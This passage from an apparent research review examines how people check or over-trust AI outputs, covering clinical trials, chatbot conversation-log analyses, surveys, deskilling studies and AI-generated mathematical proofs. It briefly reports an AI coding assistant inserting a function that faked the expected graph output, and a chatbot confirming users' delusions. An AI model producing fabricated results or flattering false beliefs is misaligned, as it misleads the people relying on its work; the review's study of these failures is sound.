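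But the very experienced radiologists were still wrong on more than half the mammograms for which they received a wrong suggestion. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after learning that the system was unreliable.

In the trials with chatbots, seniority made little visible difference. Everett and colleagues found no significant effect of years of experience on scores. In Goh and colleagues' trial, GPT-4 was associated with a gain of 0.5 points for fully qualified physicians and 3 points for those still in training, but neither gain differed clearly from zero. These results provide little evidence about who catches errors, since neither team planted any and the AI was usually right.

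Years of practice may also be a poor measure of skill at a particular task. Berger and colleagues instead sorted people by their accuracy without AI. The most accurate people also did best with AI advice. In the simulations, having a second person settle disagreements raised accuracy over the usual arrangement by 8 points for the weakest performers and by only 1.9 for the strongest.

Skilled people can also reject advice that would have helped them. Professional forecasters did so in the experiments by Logg and colleagues, and the physicians using GPT-5.4 left out good suggestions. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians working on hormone disorders sometimes followed wrong suggestions and sometimes failed to adopt right ones. Margondai and colleagues also cite work by Agarwal and colleagues in which people gave correct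 AI advice too little weight.

Expertise seems to protect people mainly when they can do the task well themselves and have the evidence in front of them, as a radiologist does with a scan. It protects them less when they have to judge a long argument about an unfamiliar disease. As systems overtake experts at more tasks, the main risk may become that experts overrule a system that is right.

### Real patients and natural errors

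Trials with professionals add to laboratory experiments by testing people who are skilled at the task. A student who follows a chatbot's wrong answer to a puzzle may not know how to check it, but a radiologist who follows a wrong suggestion about a scan has spent years learning to read scans. The tasks are also closer to ordinary work than the puzzles and film questions used in the laboratory.

Written cases still leave out much of that work. The researchers have already selected the relevant facts, whereas a physician with a patient has to decide what to ask. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised study that came closer to a real consultation. An AI listened to simulated consultations and made suggestions while physicians were still gathering information.

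Patients who consult a chatbot directly have to decide what to tell it, so the pair can fail before there is any output to judge. *SymptomAI* (2026) describes a study that randomly assigned 13,917 people in the United States to five versions of a symptom-checking chatbot. The researchers expected at least one version that asked follow-up questions to produce better lists of possible diagnoses than one that let users steer the conversation. Everyone used a chatbot and clinicians assessed its lists, so this comparison tests how well a system draws information out of people, not whether those people would notice a wrong answer.

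In most of these trials, physicians' mistakes could not harm patients. In real practice, physicians might check the AI's output more because they fear harming someone, or less because they have a full waiting room. Margondai and colleagues mention a randomised trial in ordinary colonoscopy practice in which AI assistance did not help doctors detect more growths. Researchers disagree about whether such assistance also weakens doctors' skill.

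The planted errors limit what the trials can show about everyday reliance. The mammography suggestions were wrong on 30% of the later scans, and the flawed recommendations in Pakistan were wrong on half the cases. If the inexperienced radiologists behaved the same way with a system that was wrong on only 5% of scans, they would score about 77%, while the system alone would score 95%. They would lose about 4 points on scans with wrong suggestions and about 19 on scans with right ones, so most of their errors would come from departing from right suggestions. They would probably learn to follow a system this accurate more closely, which would recover some of the 19 points but might also lead them to accept even more of its rare mistakes.

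## What users do in real conversations, and what they say they do

People who use a chatbot for their own purposes can check its answers however they like, or not at all, and nobody has planted errors in those answers. Researchers study this use by analysing conversation records or asking users about their habits.

### How people reply to an answer

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed conversations that users of ChatGPT and three other chatbots had made public or agreed to share with researchers. They paired each answer with the user's next message. In 368,644 of these pairs, the answer contained something a person could check and the user's message responded to it.

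Biswas and Lin measure scrutiny as the share of replies in which users check or challenge the answer, and found it to be 28.7%. In the other replies, users went on without visible doubt. Suppose a chatbot tells the council officer that 23% of households in her city rent privately. The study would count her reply as checking if she asks for the source, and as challenging if she writes that the census gives 21%, whether or not she is right. If she asks for a paragraph about the figure, it would count as accepting.

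A language model assigned these labels. A human reviewer judged samples without seeing the labels and agreed with 81% of the "accepting" labels, 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" labels. Accepting was by far the largest group and had the most errors, so 28.7% is probably too low. If the reviewer was always right, the true share is between about 29% and 44%.

An officer who confirms the 23% in the census table and then asks for her paragraph is counted as accepting, just like a colleague who never looked. Someone who copies the answer and closes the window isn't counted, because she never replies. The records also don't show which answers were right, so a low rate of scrutiny could mean that users were careless or that the answers were good.

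### Authorities without links

About 32% of the answers mentioned research, experts, a report or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. Biswas and Lin identified these mentions by searching for certain phrases, and about a third of the matches in a small sample they reviewed were wrong. Correcting for this lowers the share to about 21%, still about 16 times the share with a web address.

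Users may have seen more links than the records contain, because the ChatGPT and Gemini records have no separate place for sources shown beside an answer. The records from Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, have one, but 40% of the Perplexity answers that seemed to cite a source had none attached.

Unlike a link, a mention of official statistics does little to make checking easier for the officer. It may even discourage her from checking if it makes her think the system has already done so.

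### What goes with checking and with challenging

Biswas and Lin also compared replies to answers with and without certain features, after adjusting for factors such as topic, model and answer length. In the table, 1.5 means the ratio of checking (or challenging) replies to accepting replies was 1.5 times as high when the answer had that feature. The figures for web addresses come from an analysis that adjusted for the model in less detail.

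| The answer contained | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| A web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| A disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| A suggestion to verify something | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| A mention of an outside authority | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| An expression of uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |

Most features of the system's answers went with both more checking and more challenging by users. Only uncertainty was clearly linked more to checking than to challenging, and the difference was small. It was larger in conversations about technical problems, where users checked uncertain answers slightly more (1.08) and challenged them less (0.86). When people were looking for information, refusals went with a much larger increase in challenging (2.93) than in checking (1.83). Users have a reason to ask a question when they are told that a fault might have two causes, and a reason to argue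 when the system refuses a request.

These comparisons can't show that a link or a disclaimer makes people question an answer. A chatbot may add disclaimers on subjects that people dispute anyway, and users who ask for links may already have doubts. Experiments on links and disclaimers avoid this problem because the researchers decide who sees them.

The features of an answer poorly predicted how the user would reply. Predictions based on them scored 0.55, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on the topic, the user's purpose and the position in the conversation did slightly better, at 0.59.

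### Why scrutiny clusters

Users question nearly everything in some conversations and almost nothing in others. Biswas and Lin could count 18,847 conversations with at least five exchanges. In the most heavily questioned tenth, more than 70% of users' replies contained a question or objection. If every reply had the same 28.7% chance of containing one, fewer than 3% of conversations would reach that level.

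Users were 25.5 percentage points more likely to scrutinize a reply after scrutinizing an earlier one than after accepting one. Most of that difference arises because some conversations contain more scrutiny from start to finish, though finding one reason for doubt may also make a user more suspicious of the next answer. When Biswas and Lin compared replies only with others in the same conversation, the difference almost disappeared in conversations with at least five exchanges and was about 4 points in those with at least ten.

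They also shuffled the replies within each conversation. About three-quarters of the tendency for one challenge to follow another remained after the shuffling, so that part can't depend on the order of the replies.

The task explains some of the clustering. Of the conversations that began with a request for technical help, 14% were in the most heavily questioned tenth, compared with 5% of those that began with a writing task. Users who run a faulty fix soon see it fail and come back to complain, but they get no error message when a paragraph is weak. Some users may also be more sceptical than others, and in some conversations the system may repeatedly get the same thing wrong.

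### Work that looks finished

Anthropic (2026), which makes the chatbot Claude, examined 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026 for its AI Fluency Index. It used a language model to look for 11 behaviors it regards as signs of skilled use. In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, program or interactive tool.

People who asked Claude for artifacts gave it more direction. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely than other users to clarify their goal, 14.5 points more likely to specify a format and 13.4 points more likely to provide examples. But they were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (by 3.7) or question Claude's reasoning (by 3.1).

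Anthropic offers three explanations. People may treat work as finished because it looks finished. Artifacts may also come from tasks where facts matter less than appearance or function, such as designing an app's screens. Or people may test the work outside the chat, by running the program or showing the draft to a colleague.

Comparing different kinds of artifacts would help distinguish these explanations. If people are running programs elsewhere, the drop should be larger for code than for written reports. If a polished appearance is the cause, people should question a formatted report less than a plain answer that makes the same claims. The Index combines all artifacts, so it can't show which explanation is right.

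When Claude produced an artifact, people raised fewer doubts, even though they were 9.7 percentage points more likely to ask for changes. This makes it less likely that they raised fewer doubts because they simply took the first version and left. By contrast, across the whole sample, people who refined Claude's work were 5.6 times as likely to question its reasoning as those who didn't, though they may just have had longer conversations and so more chances to do it.

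People also seem to question plans more than single steps. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the coding agent Claude Code reject 39% of its plans but approve 97% of its requests for permission to act, most of which are probably routine.

### Handing over beliefs, values and decisions

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which users risked losing their own judgment altogether. They used language models to assess 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025 for three risks, and Anthropic published the rates. A conversation might give the user false beliefs, replace her moral judgments with Claude's, or lead her to hand over decisions that depend on her values.

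| What the user might hand over | Example of a severe case | How often severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about facts | Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 |
| Judgments of value | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions in different areas of life to Claude | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases of each kind were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. A chatbot failing to correct a mistaken statistic would count as mild.

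None of these figures estimates how often people accept outputs without judging them. The officer who pastes in a correct 23% without reading it would not appear in the table, because the figure is accurate and her personal values aren't involved. Sharma and colleagues ask whether deference leaves someone with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that don't fit their own values. They don't treat deference as harmful in itself.

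The risk was highest in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind, as did about 5% of those about health and 5% of those about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of conversations. Users typically asked for the judgment themselves, with questions such as "am I wrong?" and "what should I do?", and rarely pushed back. Some asked for complete messages to partners or relatives and appeared to send them unchanged.

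The rates for severe cases are rough. In tests, the model's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. That is a loose standard on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe, because a rater who called every conversation mild would meet it for all but the severe cases. Severe cases are so rare that even a few false alarms matter. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe for false beliefs, those mistakes would be about two-thirds of the severe cases in the first row. Sharma and colleagues say that their method doesn't give precise estimates.

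They also found signs that some users had already been harmed. In about 1 conversation in 2,000, a user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief or acted on one. In about 1 in 5,500, a user had acted against their own values, such as by sending a message Claude had drafted that they later regretted. The real numbers are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message may never return to the chat to say so.

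Sharma and colleagues examined how users felt about such conversations using a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted moral judgments that weren't their own. This is unsurprising, because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret.

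Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs gave more favourable ratings than average. Someone who believes a false answer has no reason to give it a low rating, so good ratings are weak evidence that users have judged what they read.

### Confidence and critical thinking

Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) point out in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* that conversation logs record what users do but can't explain why. To find out why, researchers have to ask them. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used AI at least once a week. The workers described 936 occasions on which they had used it at work. Campus Technology's *Study* (2025) reports that workers with more confidence in AI tended to think less critically about its output, while those with more confidence in their own skills thought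 more critically.

This result could come from either careless trust or good judgment. A worker who knows from experience that a system handles a task well has less reason to check its output, and she would truthfully report both high confidence and little critical thinking. The cause could also run the other way, because someone who never checks answers rarely finds mistakes that would lower her confidence.

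The survey measured the thinking that people noticed in themselves, and the kind of thinking they do may be changing. Lee and colleagues found that it shifts towards verifying information, fitting the system's responses into one's own work and overseeing the task. A worker who used to write reports and now corrects ones drafted by a system might feel she is making less effort, even though she checks more of a machine's claims than before.

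### People who choose what to check

Some people decide in advance which outputs to examine. *Beyond Tools* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with seven people in South Korea who used language models for tasks ranging from research to choosing clothes. Participants handed over tasks they considered unimportant and followed the suggestions without further analysis. One doctoral student did this with his course assignments to save his energy for research, knowing that the results might be worse. Another student let a chatbot plan his travel but chose his own laptop because he enjoyed electronics.

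These people judged which tasks to hand over, then accepted the outputs without judging them. Kim and colleagues conclude that acceptance rates are a poor measure of overreliance, and they worry more about people who adopt a model's reasoning without considering alternatives. Their participants did not always want an independent opinion. One asked ChatGPT rather than his friends about impulse purchases because he expected it to tell him what he wanted to hear.

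Six of the seven also used chatbots to test their own ideas, for example by asking whether an answer made sense before giving it in class. The chatbot then judges the person's idea, and the person may or may not judge the chatbot's verdict. Someone who stays silent in class because a chatbot called her answer wrong has accepted its output, even though no one else can see that she did.

Viana and colleagues interviewed 36 graduate students at an American university, and 31 said they verified outputs outside language models. Twelve compared answers from different models. One student had stopped asking for research papers because weeding out the invented ones took as long as finding real ones.

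Even people who know the risks can miss an error. One student who used AI to write code for statistics found that a graph stayed the same whatever data went into it. The AI had added a function that generated the output it predicted the student would want. The student had accepted the code without noticing this, and could not have reported the error in an interview held before the problem with the graph appeared. Participants may also have overstated how much they check, since few researchers want to admit to using unverified facts.

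### Students who gave up judgment and took it back

*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 software engineering students who designed and built a web application in teams over a semester, in a course that encouraged them to use AI. The researchers surveyed the students three times and held group discussions with eight of the teams.

Many of the students didn't know the programming tools they needed and felt the deadlines were too short. AI helped them start their projects, but some ended up with code they couldn't understand or fix, so they asked AI to fix it. When a researcher asked one group what they did with information they couldn't verify, a student answered, "Cross your fingers", and several others nodded. Another student tried to check a model's answer by asking a second model, which gave a similar answer.

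One student explained that nobody on the team felt they knew more than the AI, so they saw no reason not to trust it. This reasoning resembles the philosophical case for deferring to an authority, and trusting the AI may have been reasonable for any single answer. But the team also had to maintain the program, and accepting each answer on trust left them less able to handle the next error.

Students repeatedly denied that they had let AI make decisions about the design of their software. Yet one wrote in a survey that AI had told them which files they needed for the part of the application users don't see, and what to put in those files, which settles much of the design. Cassee and colleagues suggest that students may not have recognised how important those choices were. The denial and the example they quote come from different students, so they don't prove that any one student was mistaken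 about their own use of AI. Another student acknowledged that they "probably" didn't register how often the AI was wrong.

Some students kept judging the AI's work throughout. One who had used the same tools in a work placement reviewed all the code that the AI wrote and could fix it when it failed. Others had stopped judging it but started again. After its project failed just before a deadline, one team spent three hours watching tutorials on the software framework it was using, and concluded that the AI couldn't handle the framework without more guidance. Other students asked for small changes that they could test one at a time, or edited the AI's plan before it wrote any code. More generous deadlines and a class on working with AI seem to have helped.

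People who went back to judging AI's outputs for themselves didn't always use it less. One student, under pressure to produce code, still relied on it heavily but gained more control by limiting each conversation to a single problem.

In the multiple-choice surveys, almost all the students agreed that AI saved time or helped them reach their goals, though about 15 disagreed that it had helped them learn. These answers gave little sign that students had stopped judging the code. Cassee and colleagues learned this only from the discussions and from answers in the students' own words. A survey that asks people to rate their own checking may therefore miss the people who check least.

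### Comparing records with accounts

Of 36 graduate students, 31 (86%) said they verified outputs, while users in the conversation records questioned only 28.7% of answers. The students need not have exaggerated, because the first figure is a share of people and the second is a share of answers. A student who looks up one answer in ten can truthfully say that she verifies outputs, and if she does it in another window, all ten appear in the records as accepted.

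The officer's 23% could produce any of these combinations:

| What she does with the figure | In the conversation record | In her own account | Has she judged it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the census table, then carries on chatting | Accepting | Checked | Yes |
| Asks for a link and reads the table | Checking | Checked | Yes |
| Asks "Are you sure?" and accepts a yes | Checking | Checked | No |
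| Skims the answer and notices nothing odd | Accepting | Probably checked | Only for obvious errors |
| Pastes it in to meet a deadline | Accepting | Unchecked, if she admits it | No |

When a user asks the system "Are you sure?", both the record and her own account show that she checked, but the check isn't independent because the reassurance comes from the system that gave the answer. Records give a low rate of checking and interviews give a high one, but the true rate could be lower than both, because both can include checks that tested nothing.

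A study could measure how far users' reports differ from their behavior by collecting both from the same people. Volunteers could share their conversations and browsing histories and say each evening which answers they had checked. The browsing histories would show many checks that don't appear in the conversations, and would also show that people had not made some of the checks they remembered. Researchers would still need to know which answers were wrong to find out whether the checks had caught any errors.

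## Studies over time of whether reliance wears down the ability to judge

Some of the software engineering students who accepted AI's code without judging it later found that they couldn't fix it. Their experience suggests that accepting outputs unjudged could make people worse at judging later ones. People need skill in a subject to judge outputs about it, and they need practice to gain and keep that skill. Relying on a system takes away some of that practice. Bainbridge's plant operators were in a similar position, because they had to check a computer that had taken over their work.

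The rule for when a check is worth its cost implies that such a loss could lead to further loss. The council officer's £20 checks catch 80% of errors, so when the system is 95% reliable, each check prevents £40 of losses on average. If she fell out of practice at reading census tables and caught only 35% of errors, each check would prevent an average of £17.50, less than its £20 cost. She would then have a reason to stop checking, which would leave her with even less practice.

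*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling, which is losing an ability one already has, from never-skilling, which is failing to develop it because AI does the work that would have taught it. Researchers have looked for deskilling mainly in experienced doctors and for never-skilling mainly in students.

### Colonoscopies without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. Doctors then had the system on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

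Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The later patients were also slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, and more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients probably remain. She also points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

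The clinics also became much busier. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that tired or hurried doctors may have found fewer adenomas. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits.

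In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, though the difference was not significant after adjustment. A change in patients or workload would lower detection rates both with and without AI, but so would a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 per patient before and 0.063 after). According to Margondai and colleagues, critics find this hard to reconcile with a genuine loss of skill.

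In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who have AI may search each image less closely and attend more to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to give a definitive answer.

A Norwegian trial tested whether any loss of skill lasts after doctors stop using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

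| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31% after adjustment. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the confidence interval runs from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise, so a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely. But AI hadn't helped these doctors even while it was on. They may never have relied on it much, in which case their skills had little reason to decline.

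Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may do worse without AI only while they still use it on other days, and recover once they stop using it. That would be more like a habit of waiting for the system's marks than a lost skill, though it would still matter to patients seen on days when the system was off.

### Ten years of maths practice

Rismanchian and colleagues looked for signs that students were practising less in 3.2 million records from ALEKS, an online maths platform, between 2015 and 2025. They couldn't see which students used AI, so they compared two kinds of problem. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds, but a graph problem is much harder to hand over because she has to read a plot and work with an interactive graph. If students had become faster, or the course had become easier, they should have spent less time on both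 kinds.

After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the time college students spent on word problems fell by about 2.8% a quarter relative to graph problems, or 26.9% over eleven quarters. The fall was 31.3% for high school students and 9.0% for middle school students. Fifth-graders, who presumably have less freedom to use a chatbot, showed no detectable change.

The researchers compared supervised and unsupervised students on a college placement test. Unsupervised students became 11.6% faster at word problems, but supervised students did not. That difference is hard to explain unless unsupervised students were using AI.

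The same test includes some randomly assigned questions on what students remember. Under supervision, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who would otherwise have got 60% right would get about 53%. Without supervision, the odds rose by 85%, which would take the same student to about 74%. A college that saw only the unsupervised scores would think its students were improving.

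The confidence interval for the fall is wide, from 2% to 44%. The researchers also couldn't follow individual students from practice to test, so they don't know whether those who hurried through practice were the ones who later forgot the material.

### Answers, hints and explanations

Randomised trials can show more directly whether AI access affects learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial with about a thousand high-school maths students, published by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in 2025. Students who practised with ordinary GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided. Another group, whose version gave hints instead of solutions, did 127% better in practice than the students without AI, and its exam scores were not detectably lower than theirs. This suggests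 that the first group learned less because it was given solutions, not because it had help.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied learning at work by asking 52 mostly junior software engineers to write code with Trio, a programming library new to them. Some had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. These engineers averaged 50% on a quiz taken without AI straight afterwards, compared with 67% for those who had worked without it. They had finished the coding only about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance.

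The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the company's summary of the experiment, suggests this is because engineers without AI made more mistakes and learned from fixing them. These questions come close to testing judgment, because engineers have to find an error in AI-written code before they can reject the code for it.

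Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how people used the assistant.

| Way of using the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
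| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Had it find errors in their code or verify it | 4 | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the engineers without AI, and the other 12 averaged 33%. People who left the checking to the assistant scored lowest. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked it to fix their code may have been struggling already. The same problem affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help went on to solve 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked.

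AI can also improve what people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly gave some students AI while they studied, then tested everyone without it. Fan reports that AI access raised the scores of the 211 students by 0.27 standard deviations. Some of this gain may have come from cheating, since students with AI access were more likely to break the rules of the first test, but excluding rule-breakers still left a gain of 0.15 to 0.27. A smaller gain remained a week later. Students who had asked the AI to explain concepts benefited most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

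Fan also describes a study with a longer delay, in which Barcaui gave 120 students a surprise test after 45 days. Students who had studied with unrestricted access to a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way.

### Brain recordings

A study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine or with neither. According to Margondai and colleagues, the more outside help people had, the less connectivity the recordings showed between brain regions. In the first session, 83% of those using a language model couldn't accurately quote from the essay they had just written.

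The sample was small, and a published critique by Kohrs and colleagues (2026) documents problems in the analysis and reporting. Even if the recordings are sound, lower connectivity during a task suggests that people were doing less of the work at the time, which doesn't show that they had become less able to do it.

### Why a lost skill might not matter

People have handed many skills over to tools without obvious harm. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. They also cite an analysis of 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults, in which those who used digital technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment, though healthier people may also be more likely to use it.

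Calculators are a weak precedent for judging AI outputs, because hardly anyone needs to judge a calculator's answers. The same will be true of AI on tasks where it is almost always right or where software can check its work. People who lose the ability to judge outputs on those tasks lose little protection against errors. Losing that ability is a concern where a hospital or other employer still relies on someone to catch the system's mistakes.

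Margondai and colleagues report that automation has left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Pilots need those abilities to notice when the automation is wrong. Van de Sande and colleagues accept that doctors can safely hand some tasks over to AI, but recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it.

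People may also get better at judging a system as they get to know it. The officer might forget how to read a census table but learn that her chatbot gets figures wrong for cities whose boundaries have changed. She would be less skilled at working unaided but better at telling the chatbot's correct answers from its wrong ones. But learning this depends on finding out when the system was wrong, and an update to the model can make the knowledge obsolete.

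Finally, people can use AI to practise. Fan describes a trial with 968 adults in which people practised responding with empathy while an AI assessed and guided their attempts. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

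### What a decisive study would measure

The main studies tested earlier steps in the argument that reliance wears down judgment, but none measured whether people became worse at telling a system's right outputs from its wrong ones.

| Study | Practice | Skill without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Not measured | Lower, on days without AI |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Not measured | No clear change after AI |
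| Rismanchian and colleagues | Less time on word problems | Lower |
| Bastani and colleagues | Not measured | Lower with solutions, no clear change with hints |
| Shen and Tamkin | Fewer errors to fix | Lower |
| Contractor and Reyes | Not measured | Higher |

There is also little long-term research. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) found 584 empirical papers on such effects. Only 21 concerned AI, and most of those relied on self-reports.

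Fan proposes linking students' records of AI use, with their consent, to tests they take without AI, including delayed tests and new kinds of problem. Researchers would measure students' ability at the start, then randomly assign them to systems that give answers, give hints, or comment on their own attempts. Fan expects effects of only 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations in ordinary use. Even a simple comparison of two groups would need about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1.

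To test the whole argument, researchers would also have to give people a mixture of right and wrong AI outputs every few months and record which ones they accept. The argument would be well supported if people's unaided skill and their ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones both fell, and fell most among those who had practised least. If only unaided skill fell, people would still have their ability to judge. A final period without AI would help distinguish a lost skill from a temporary habit.

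Researchers would need to test people on outputs of the same difficulty throughout a study, even as the systems people used every day improved. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether people had become worse at catching errors or the errors had become harder to catch.

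## Cases of outputs checked and outputs passed on unread

The main questions about each of the following cases are who could reject the output, what test they used, and who had to answer for it afterwards. Some people tested outputs that were extremely hard to check, while others passed on outputs they could have checked in minutes.

### A proof found without supervision

In 2026, an Anthropic employee asked an internal version of Claude to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that depend on a certain problem being hard. The model instead found a faster way to solve the problem. It had no human input during the session and wrote 16 million tokens (word fragments).

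The new method also applied to 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers. For decades nobody found a method with a lower exponent, and researchers built a whole theory on the assumption that nobody would. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes that assumption by lowering the exponent to 1.9992. For a million numbers, this saves only about 1% of the steps, even ignoring overheads.

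Anthropic had sent the algorithm to the two researchers, who specialise in such problems. They describe their role as understanding, simplifying, strengthening and extending it. They replaced one piece of the model's argument with results that others had already proved, and they worked out a new version that answers queries one at a time. They had tried similar approaches with different algebraic identities and failed, so they were well placed to notice if the crucial step didn't work. They take full responsibility for the paper.

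*A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, settles a question that had been open for decades about finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a network. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the researchers as saying that AI generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

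Simplifying a proof is better evidence of judgment than reproducing it without mistakes. A person has to know what a step is for before they can take it out. Someone who pasted in the proof unread could vouch for it in the same words, but probably couldn't shorten it. In Ashby's terms, the machine did nearly all the searching here and the researchers did some of the selecting.

Their readers mostly rely on them. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on finding the shortest routes through a network, cited the new algorithm in the same month that it appeared. This is the chain of reliance that Hardwig described, and it ends with three people who say they examined the argument. Other researchers have also worked through the 3SUM result. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared in the same month as the original.

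### What a machine-checked proof leaves to people

Alman and Vassilevska Williams also used Claude to check mathematical details, so part of their testing depended on the system that had produced the result. Lean, a language for writing proofs, provides a more independent check. A Lean proof is explicit enough for a small program to test every step against the rules of logic. The program rejects any proof with a false step, however fluent the argument is and whoever wrote it.

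After the two researchers had finished their paper, Anthropic used a model to write the paper's main results in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Lean would have rejected a faulty proof, so it doesn't matter much that an AI wrote the Lean version. People no longer need to check the steps, but they do need to check that the theorem in Lean means what they think it means.

Small details in a definition can lead a reader to misunderstand a theorem that Lean has correctly accepted. For example, Lean's subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and someone could misread "a − b = 0" as "a equals b". For a result such as the one on 3SUM, a reader would want to check how the Lean version defines a step of computation, since a definition that left out some of the work could make any algorithm look fast.

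A reader also has to check which results the Lean version covers. For 3SUM and the related problem of finding all the shortest paths in a network, it covers the results for integers but not the paper's separate results for real numbers. For shortest paths, the exponent in Lean is 2.99942, while the paper's headline figure is 2.9995. The difference is harmless because the Lean result is slightly stronger and implies the paper's, but a reader has to compare the two to know that.

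Aaronson writes that Lean certifies proofs to a standard well above what journals normally require. He is impatient with people who call a proof false because its Lean files contain unused code or differ slightly from the written paper. He is right that such differences don't necessarily affect the theorem. If the Lean statement is the intended one and the software accepts the proof, the theorem holds even if the written explanation has a mistake, but a difference in the statement itself would be serious.

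### Correct but not understood

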